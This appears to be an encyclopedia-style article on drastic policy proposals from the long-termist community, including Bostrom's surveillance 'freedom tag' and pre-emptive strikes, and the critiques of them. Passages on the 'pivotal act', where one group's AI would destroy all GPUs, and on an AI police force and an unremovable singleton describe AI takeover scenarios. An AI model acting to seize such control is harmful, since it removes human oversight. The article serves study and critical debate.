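# Extreme policy proposals from the long-termist community, and why some observers reject them

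## What long-termism claims and what counts as an extreme proposal

Long-termism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Philosophers at Oxford developed it in the 2000s and 2010s, and it overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can with a given amount of money or time. Some long-termists and their associates have proposed or discussed drastic measures against dangerous technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). These measures range from surveillance of whole populations to a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Critics object to the measures and often blame the philosophy for them.

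### Existential risk and the size of the future

The central concept is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (2002) as the category of risks that are both global and terminal. Most later writers use the definition from his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in which an existential risk threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential to develop well.

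Existential risk includes more than extinction. Humanity might survive but never reach what Bostrom calls technological maturity, which is close to the greatest feasible control over nature. It might reach maturity in a dismal and irreparable form, or reach it in good shape and ruin itself later. Bostrom expects most of the danger to come from future technologies, including machine intelligence. He reports that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 percent, but warns that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

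He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why the loss would be so large. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between the first two outcomes, but he thought the difference between the last two was greater. Only extinction would prevent all future human history, and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

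Bostrom turned the thought into arithmetic. Suppose Earth remains habitable for 10⁹ years and supports 10⁹ people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life or, at roughly a century each, 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose that some action lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. Its expected value (the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up) is then

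10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. And this is his cautious case, with no space travel and no minds running on computers. With computer minds he gets at least 10⁵² lives. Give that figure only a 1 percent chance of being right, cut the risk by a mere 10⁻²⁰, and the product is still 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own text puts it at 10²⁰, which undershoots his premises.)

The result depends on assumptions that he sets out beforehand: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Without that last assumption, most of the 10¹⁶ drops out of the sum. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad also argues that such estimates are inflated.

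Bostrom derives from the arithmetic a maxim he calls maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The article can be read as treating maxipok as an overriding imperative or as a modest aid to prioritization. Bostrom calls it at best a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends, but he also writes, in discussing policy implications, that one can make a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction strictly above every other global public good.

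### Weak and strong long-termism

The term "long-termism" covers two claims of very different strength. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, separated them in a reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), a post by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger well known in the community. In MacAskill's wording, long-termism makes the interests of future generations *a* key moral priority of our time, while strong long-termism makes them *the* key priority. He is more confident of the weaker claim and prefers to promote it, partly because he thinks both recommend the same actions most of the time.

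Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest defense of the strong claim in *The case for strong longtermism*. Their main thesis is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to start long after the decision, say 100 years.

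"The Case for Strong Longtermism," by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, compares spending $100 on malaria bednets with spending it to prevent extinction. Bednets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as roughly the most that money can do in the near term. Their estimates of how many people are still to come range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Even on the lowest estimate, $100 would match the bednets if it lowered the probability of extinction by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The larger scenarios dominate any probability-weighted average, because a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans settle the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives by itself.

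The claims so far concern the value of outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill also defend strong long-termism about duty, a separate thesis that needs a premise linking value to what we ought to do. In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines one candidate, the Stakes Principle, according to which ordinary moral constraints become insignificant when enough value is at stake, and one ought simply to do whatever is best. He finds strong grounds to reject it. This matters a great deal for drastic policy, because a person can accept every number above and still hold that a government may not spy on, imprison or bomb people for the sake of expected value.

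Greaves and MacAskill also analyze milder decisions than the ones their critics use as examples. They ask how a society or an individual should spend money, and which career a person should choose. To prove half of their thesis, they leave out every option that is expected to do net harm in the near future. They think this omission doesn't matter for their purpose, and for a choice between charities it probably doesn't. Anyone defending a policy that hurts people now for the sake of later generations has to extend the argument.

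Critics usually have the strong form in mind. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp define long-termism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decision-making. They accept the simpler moral claim that future individuals matter.

### Who "the community" is

The phrase "the long-termist community" covers several groups rather than a single organization. Philosophers such as Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill supplied the theory, and effective altruist funders supplied money. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, with a focus on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The "rationalists" around Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley began with an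 interest in clear reasoning and came to hold some of the most pessimistic expectations about AI. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, address the public and legislators.

These people read and sometimes fund one another, but they want different things. The funders have paid for research meant to make advanced AI safe to build, while Yudkowsky wants development stopped. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, complain that no single text unifies the AI safety community, so opponents have no standard argument to answer. They choose Yudkowsky as the community's central figure and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard statement of its case.

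In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observes that long-termist effective altruists now give more attention to AI risks other than extinction than they did a decade ago. She suggests this is because alignment looks more promising and worries about government in the United States have grown, and she suspects social causes too. If she is right, the people most willing to call themselves long-termists have been moving away from the fear of extinction that drives the demand for a shutdown.

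### How drastic a proposal is

Four questions make it possible to compare proposals without first settling the philosophy.

- What does it forbid? A limit on the largest training runs affects a few companies. A duty to wear a camera affects everyone.
- Whom does it bind: the firms that sign, the citizens of one country, or the whole world, including states that never agreed?
- Who enforces it, and by what means? The range runs from public promises through fines and inspections to prison and, in Yudkowsky's case, airstrikes on data centers.
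- Can anyone undo it? Some measures lapse on a fixed date. Others create powers that their holders may not give back.

A proposal can be mild by one of these measures and severe by another. For example, a treaty might bind every country but expire after five years, while a single state might permanently ban superintelligence within its own borders.

A permanent ban on building superintelligence poses a particular problem for long-termists. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and he includes the ability to build superintelligent minds among the powers of a technologically mature civilization. By his definition, a ban that lasted forever could therefore be one of the disasters that long-termists most want to avoid. This gives a consistent long-termist a reason to prefer a pause with a condition for ending it. Someone who cares only about people now living has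 no such reason to care what happens to the ban after those people die.

### How far the author means it

Writers also differ in how far they commit themselves to drastic ideas. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, recommends that governments shut down the training of advanced AI. Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a conditional argument. He argues that if some future invention makes the destruction of civilization very likely under present forms of government, only far stronger policing and global governance could prevent it, and he sketches a surveillance system that might do so. A writer who makes a conditional argument claims that the conclusion follows from the premise, but may doubt the premise itself.

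A thought experiment commits its author to even less. Parfit imagined a nuclear war without proposing one. *Pascal's mugging*, as an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum describes it, combines enormous stakes with a minuscule probability, and philosophers use it to find out where expected-value reasoning breaks down.

Other views come from critics' accounts of what people believe. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, wrote in the week after the 2023 pause letter that Bostrom "has advocated for" a global surveillance network, and that for long-termists the happiness of trillions "justifies any means". "Has advocated for" presents Bostrom's conditional argument as a recommendation, and "any means" is hard to reconcile with his remark that maxipok has no absolute validity. CoinDesk's *AI Boosters Would Sacrifice Humanity for a Simulacra* (2023) attributed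 the rejection of privacy to Yudkowsky's "AI Safety" movement, although the best-known surveillance scenario is Bostrom's.

The critics' objection still has some merit. A writer who thinks the condition is fairly likely to hold, and then describes the cameras and officers in detail, is partly recommending them. Officials who like the design may also ignore the condition.

### Why "long-termist" is often the wrong label

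Alexander wrote in his 2022 post that anyone under about 50 should consider that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and people can find this alarming without holding any view about the year 30,000.

The long-termist premise matters most when an action would reduce the risk of extinction only slightly. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the risk by Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ saves 80 of them in expectation. That is well worth doing, but it doesn't justify reorganizing the world. Counting the 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected number saved to 100 million. But a person who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 percent already expects 800 million deaths among the living, and can argue for severe measures on that ground alone. For a case between these two, Alexander estimates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 present lives, which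 effective charities could save for about $30 million. He doubts that long-termists are asking for more money than that for the same chance.

The argument relies on distant generations when the probabilities are tiny, but most people who work on AI safety do not think they are tiny. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this distinction between their reasoning and what it calls reckless appeals to astronomical stakes.

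Yudkowsky has argued against chasing tiny probabilities. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that people who stake their lives on winning an enormous prize at odds of 1 in 10,000 will almost surely fail. He made an exception for cases where people have underestimated the chance, such as when the physicist Leo Szilard struggled to get Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. His TIME essay concerns deaths that he expects soon. In it, he uses safety to mean "not killing literally everyone" and argues that nobody gets a second try with superhuman AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarizes Yudkowsky's decades of warnings that an AI may soon surpass us and kill everyone on Earth.

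Some evidence does link Yudkowsky and MIRI to long-termism. In March 2023, a Twitter user asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent this outcome. According to a press report that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted as *Longtermism and AI* (2023), he replied that enough must survive "to form a viable reproductive population", because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". This is stark long-termist reasoning, since it treats the survival of the species as worth the lives of nearly everyone now alive. A critic in the New Statesman (2025) finds the same outlook in his early work, which includes vast numbers of future digital minds in its moral calculations. *Longtermism and shorttermism can disagree on nuclear war*, another forum post, maintains that MIRI's staff often sympathize with some form of long-termism, and cites Soares's view that an amazing future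 requires superintelligence.

Yudkowsky very likely cares about the distant future, and the Twitter reply suggests that he would accept terrible losses for its sake. But his public argument in TIME doesn't depend on that concern. A fair way to decide whether to attribute a proposal to long-termism is to remove the premise about future generations and see whether the argument still holds. Even insiders find this test hard to apply. In a forum discussion titled *Longtermists are perceived as power-seeking*, one member brought up the "pivotal act", an action by which one group, usually with its own powerful AI, stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Another agreed that this would be power-seeking but was unsure whether it had anything to do with long-termism.

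Long-termism does lead to different choices in some cases. Alexander gives the example of choosing between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to prefer either. A long-termist strongly prefers trying to prevent the war. Alexander thinks such choices almost never come up in practice.

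In his reply, MacAskill was less sure that the agreement would last. He warned that people who care only about the present might notice how much they stand to gain from advanced AI, judge the danger small by comparison, and want to speed up AI development. Barnett (2026) takes nearly that position in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He favors acceleration largely because he expects faster medical progress and greater prosperity for the billions of people alive today.

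## World government, surveillance and pre-emptive action, 2002 to 2022

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom recommended being ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort. He meant that a powerful state or coalition might have to attack a country that had attacked nobody.

### Pre-emption and the singleton

Bostrom gives a hypothetical example from nanotechnology, in which a leading laboratory builds an assembler, a device that can make a large range of structures with atomic precision from a design file. In this scenario, self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere are much easier to build than any defense against them, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom thinks the only option is to stop the technology from spreading until defenses exist. He hopes that most countries would accept temporary limits on the use of assemblers, along with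 thorough monitoring. These countries would form a coalition that would press the others to join and, if persuasion failed, use or threaten force.

In this scenario, Bostrom counts the mere decision to develop the technology without enough regulation as an act of aggression, because it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He says the attackers should do no more than the threat requires, and suggests that they might compensate the people of the offending country. He calls the strike a responsibility that "must not be abrogated", and wants the public to think about the moral question in advance, since democracies find it hard to act before anyone has seen the danger.

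In the same paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early and did not support halting AI development. He argued that superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world has dangerous nanotechnology but no defense against it. He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it makes regulations easier to enforce.

An appendix to the paper introduces the singleton. Bostrom worried that competition among digital minds would favor the most productive ones and squeeze out those that spend resources on things people value, such as play. A society that protected its less productive members would lose ground to societies that didn't, so protection might work only with a single independent power at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top,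 which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence would qualify.

Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He wants a good one because, he argues, it would solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But a singleton can, by definition, defeat every internal threat to its supremacy, so nobody could get rid of a bad one.

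### The urn and the semi-anarchic world

Bostrom returned to these ideas in 2019 with a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

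To illustrate what a black ball might be, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could try to keep the method secret, but other physicists would rediscover it. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed students would try to work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, cities burn and the survivors live under police raids and summary executions. In reality, a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few organizations can produce.

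The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which he defines by three features.

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, his term for watching and intercepting people so reliably that forbidden acts almost never succeed.
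- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, and no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act from self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this last group the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, over a billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. He considered a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but chose the lower threshold because he thought a disaster well short of extinction would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. So the best-known surveillance scenario from a long-termist philosopher doesn't depend on long-termism,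 and someone with no interest in future generations could accept every step of the argument.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it is unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible disasters by who causes them and why, and the type largely determines the remedy.

| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation | What would help |
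|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors with strong incentives to attack or take risks | Global governance |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary gain | Global governance, usually without close surveillance |
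| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people who overlook a hidden danger | More caution, in some cases |

The strangelets in the last row are particles of strange matter. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into this form and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations could contain a mistake. For example, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Global governance offers little protection against this type of risk, because Bostrom defines it as a case in which well-coordinated people would still go ahead.

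The paper treats artificial intelligence mostly as a Type-2a problem. In a note, Bostrom describes a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or give up its lead to someone more reckless. Surveillance of ordinary citizens would do little to prevent this. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance could even make conflicts between states worse, as the modern state's powers of taxation, conscription and propaganda did in the past. Critics who present his surveillance scheme as the long-termist policy on AI have therefore applied it to the wrong danger, at least by his classification. The scheme would become relevant if AI let small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

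### Why he settles on policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, introduce preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He finds little promise in the first two.

Stopping all technological development would require an end to invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favor selective restraint, called differential technological development, in which governments, funders and researchers slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. For example, he advises against work on laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment easier. Such restraint delays the danger, but it won't solve the problem if destruction is permanently easier than defense.

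Changing motives fails for a numerical reason. Halving the apocalyptic residual sounds like a large achievement, but Bostrom estimates that it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, or ten million, or everyone alive, a range of about four orders of magnitude. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore just as uncertain. Halving the group helps only if the number needed falls between half the group and the whole of it. That interval covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one order of magnitude. If the answer is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of four orders, the probability that halving makes the difference is

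0.3 / 4 ≈ 7.5 percent,

which is in the middle of his estimate. Where a single attacker is enough, the group would have to shrink to zero.

Bostrom also rejects several narrower measures as general solutions. Other scientists can rediscover a secret, controls on materials fail when the ingredients are everywhere, and deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die. That leaves policing and global governance. Some cases require both, because a single state that fails to monitor its people could let loose a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its people on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, the governance need not be legitimate. In theory, one superpower strong enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

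### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to provide a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

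The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be used. He also mentions a smaller version in which only people on a list "of heightened concern" would wear tags.

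Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which is under 1 percent of GDP adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly over 1 percent at market exchange rates. He thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

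The price covers only the equipment and its operation. Bostrom himself lists other risks. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and could allow a dominant ideology or the views of an intolerant majority to be imposed on every part of life. People who knew that everything was on record might become bland and guarded. A world government would be a single point of failure, so its capture by a special interest or by followers of a pernicious ideology might end political progress for good.

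Despite these dangers, he suggests that states might have to build the system before they need it. A blogger might explain tomorrow how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon. States would then have hours or days to respond, but a surveillance network takes years to build. His compromise is to build the capacity and leave most of it unused. He admits that this creates a "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that anyone who wanted to could switch on.

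### How many people want mass destruction

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 7,000 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He does not base this figure on a survey, but he points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Some critics within effective altruism think he groups very different people together. Many terrorists use violence to obtain something, so a government might bargain with them or meet some of their demands. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and probably less competent. Mass killing also seems feasible with today's technology, yet it seldom happens, which suggests that it is harder than it looks or that existing precautions work.

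This is good evidence about present technology, but the hypothesis concerns a future technology so easy to use that incompetence would no longer protect anyone. In the worst case, a single person would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The critics have given a reason to think such a technology is further away than Bostrom's examples suggest, and to try less drastic precautions first, but they haven't shown what would work if it arrived.

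In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom for the journal *Global Policy*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates many of these would-be attackers. He takes the name from Ye Wenjie, a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, an oppressive surveillance state could produce the attackers it exists to catch, and resisting totalitarianism would be a security measure.

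His main illustration is fictional, so the effect remains a hypothesis. It may also be small. If, by Bostrom's arithmetic, halving the residual removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk, then doubling it through repression should add a similarly modest amount. The people who run such a state are the larger danger.

### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, so a long-termist can't treat such a tyranny as a regrettable side effect of safety. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised proposals of this kind in 2021 as part of a wider critique of existential-risk research.

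The critics also explain how a well-intentioned system might turn into a tyranny. A government that must block dangerous inventions forever has to stay in power forever, which gives it a reason to suppress its opponents. For similar reasons, it might suppress harmless inventions that enriched the wrong people and develop terrible weapons of its own. A world government might also ignore the risks it was set up to prevent if it had the same political incentives as existing governments, many of which subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming although they are free to stop. Bostrom mentions an even worse possibility in a note, in which an AI police force suppresses all resistance and robots replace workers, so that rulers could kill much of their own population without bringing down the economy.

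He has two replies. The first is a design he calls structured transparency, in which several independent bodies must agree before the system operates and each official sees only the information she legitimately needs. The second is that a careful project begun in a calm period might prevent a cruder one begun in panic after the first city is destroyed, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny. Even if the risk rose, he thinks it might be worth accepting.

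The two replies conflict, because a system that needs several independent permissions will respond slowly, and he wants one that can respond within hours. Neither side has estimated how probable a captured surveillance state is compared with a black ball, although the whole argument depends on that comparison.

The physicist Michael Nielsen calls the proposal extreme and suspects that there are alternatives, but he takes it more seriously than most critics do. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic acts and leave people at least as free as they are now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof only where it applies. He is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, since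 Apple knows more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. He acknowledges, though, that Apple has no power of life and death over him. Bostrom's officers, by contrast, could make arrests. Nielsen leaves the design for later work.

### What nobody knows about the urn

Ćirković and Nielsen differ on how much people could learn about technologies before they are invented. Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and then tries to control the results with police. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this to the work of a good mechanic, who can't recite the specifications of every part in a car but knows how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail.

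Ćirković overstates the contrast. Bostrom amends the metaphor to allow that a ball's texture may hint at its color and that some balls are tied together. He also advises slowing particular technologies, which requires some foresight.

Nielsen is less hopeful. He describes the space of possible technologies as far larger than humanity can ever explore, in which case nobody could complete such a map. Whether an invention is catastrophic also depends on what surrounds it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, where nobody has ever seen a fire. A chemist there who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set off a blaze that consumed everything, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, they would have no reason to suspect the danger. (Nielsen has done only basic checks on the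 chemistry.)

He uses the example to challenge what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly the belief that such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even under present forms of government. He thinks many technologists assume this without arguing for it. But his point about the size of the space also leaves Bostrom without a probability for the vulnerable world hypothesis, and Bostrom says the strength of the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to that probability.

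A list of black balls could also be dangerous, because it would be useful to people who might misuse it. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can reveal how to cause harm, and Nielsen believes that early warnings about AI inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies.

Other critics expect most dangerous inventions to have antidotes, such as cheap vaccines or better masks, and would speed up progress to reach them. But after a vaccine is invented, people still have to receive it. Defenders have to protect nearly everybody, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once.

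### Does Bostrom recommend the scheme?

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends worldwide surveillance, partly because they quote different pages. Those who think he does cite the policy summary at the front of the paper, where he writes that, for a general ability to cope with inventions of this type, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the invention exists. They also cite his remark that it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens.

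His defenders reply that the second passage concerns a hypothetical biological weapon with which one malicious person could kill billions. They quote his statement that he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and his conclusion that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He also says he has left out most of the case against more surveillance because it is already well known.

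The defenders are right that Bostrom doesn't propose that any government issue freedom tags now. The first steps he suggests are modest: background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of biological equipment, and DNA made to order by a few closely monitored firms. Still, he calls the protection offered by surveillance and global governance "a considerable reason in favor" of bringing them about, and tells people who can influence these decisions that fundamental change may be the only general solution. Readers who see worldwide surveillance in the second point of a policy summary, without the objections to it, can easily take it for a recommendation. Later draft treaties would require AI chips to be registered and inspected, which is far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

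### The pivotal act

By 2022 some people in Yudkowsky's circle no longer expected states to act. They discussed a "pivotal act", in which one group would use its own AI to stop all other groups from building theirs. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, published in June 2022, Yudkowsky gave his usual example, which was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which companies train AI systems. The AI would design microscopic machines to find and destroy them.

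Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't advocate this or want to do it, because the machines would have to operate throughout a complicated world and would be needlessly hard to make safe. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would require. He thought that every act that would work was impossible to discuss politely, so he picked one he could honestly disown. He also used the example to argue that an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop other developers, so somebody would first have to make a very powerful system safe.

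Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who shares the fear of extinction, had already criticized the idea in April 2022, in a post on the negative consequences of "pivotal act" intentions. He argued that the intention does harm long before anyone can carry it out. If a laboratory plans to shut down its rivals by force, the rivals have good reason to distrust it and to hurry, and cooperation on safety becomes harder. He also argued that even if somebody must stop dangerous AI projects, it doesn't follow that one developer must do so alone. Researchers could demonstrate the danger to governments and the public, who could then impose limits with some legitimacy.

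In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much*, from October 2022, Soares doubted that governments would respond, noting that even after the COVID-19 pandemic they had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. His example weakens Critch's alternative but not the first objection, because a laboratory's rivals would feel just as threatened whether or not governments were competent.

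The case for a pivotal act, like the one for the freedom tag, does not depend on concern for future generations. Yudkowsky expected that within months or a few years of one group building a powerful AI, another group would destroy the world. That would have killed most of the people who were alive in 2022.

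## Ethical objections to reasoning from a vast future, 2016 to 2024

In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, described an atrocity that only concern for future generations could seem to justify.

### Häggström's doomsday weapon

In Häggström's example, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The agency doesn't know who or where he is, and estimates his chance of success at one in a million. Häggström feared that a president who took Bostrom's reasoning literally and worked through the arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

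With Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected number of lives saved is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰,

or 10 billion, against roughly 80 million people in Germany. A president who counted only the 8 billion people now alive would expect to save 8,000, and the attack would make no sense. The case for it depends entirely on the long-termist premise.

Häggström argues that destroying Germany would be a mistake even by the president's own reasoning, because it would upset international politics and probably add more than one in a million to the risk of a nuclear war that ends humanity. But he doubts that leaders would see this. Although he had found it hard to fault Bostrom's argument in the abstract, he concludes that some acts are forbidden however much future value is at stake.

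In his review of Häggström's book, the philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) notices a similar hesitation about milder sacrifices. Bergström observes that Häggström seems to think humanity should spend almost everything it can on preventing extinction, yet resists that conclusion. Häggström also opposes discounting the welfare of future people, but sees that without a discount, people alive today might have to reduce their own welfare to a minimum.

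### Torres's essays and the replies

In 2021, Émile Torres, a former long-termist then publishing as Phil Torres, used Häggström's worry to attack long-termism as a whole. Torres wrote in the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) that long-termism "contains all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". In a second essay, for the magazine Aeon, Torres called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", a line that circulated in online discussions such as *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021).

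In the first essay, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the second button also has an expected value of a million lives, so Torres says they would have to flip a coin. Torres adds that with Bostrom's larger numbers of future people, the right choice would be to sacrifice billions of living people for an even smaller reduction in risk.

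The word "sacrifice" obscures the difference between killing people and failing to save them. Pressing the second button leaves a million people unsaved but kills nobody, and a person can value two outcomes equally while believing that killing is worse than failing to rescue. Torres acknowledges that some long-termists want constraints of this kind, but replies that Bostrom kept pre-emptive violence and global surveillance among the options. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2019 do include these options.

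Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, accused Torres of selective quotation. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, she points out that Torres quoted Bostrom as making existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four" but left out the opening words, "for standard utilitarians". Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilization as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind" but omitted the next sentence, which suggests that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Balwit adds that Häggström, who supports long-termism, resents the use of his example against it.

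In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres replied that the criticism was aimed at the view Bostrom sets out, whatever Bostrom's private ethics. Torres argued that a theory is wrong if it implies that we should kill babies, even if practical reasons always prevent the killing. This is a fair standard for a moral theory, and strong long-termism about duty fails it unless its defenders add a limit on harm. The standard is much less useful for judging how likely anyone is to act on the theory.

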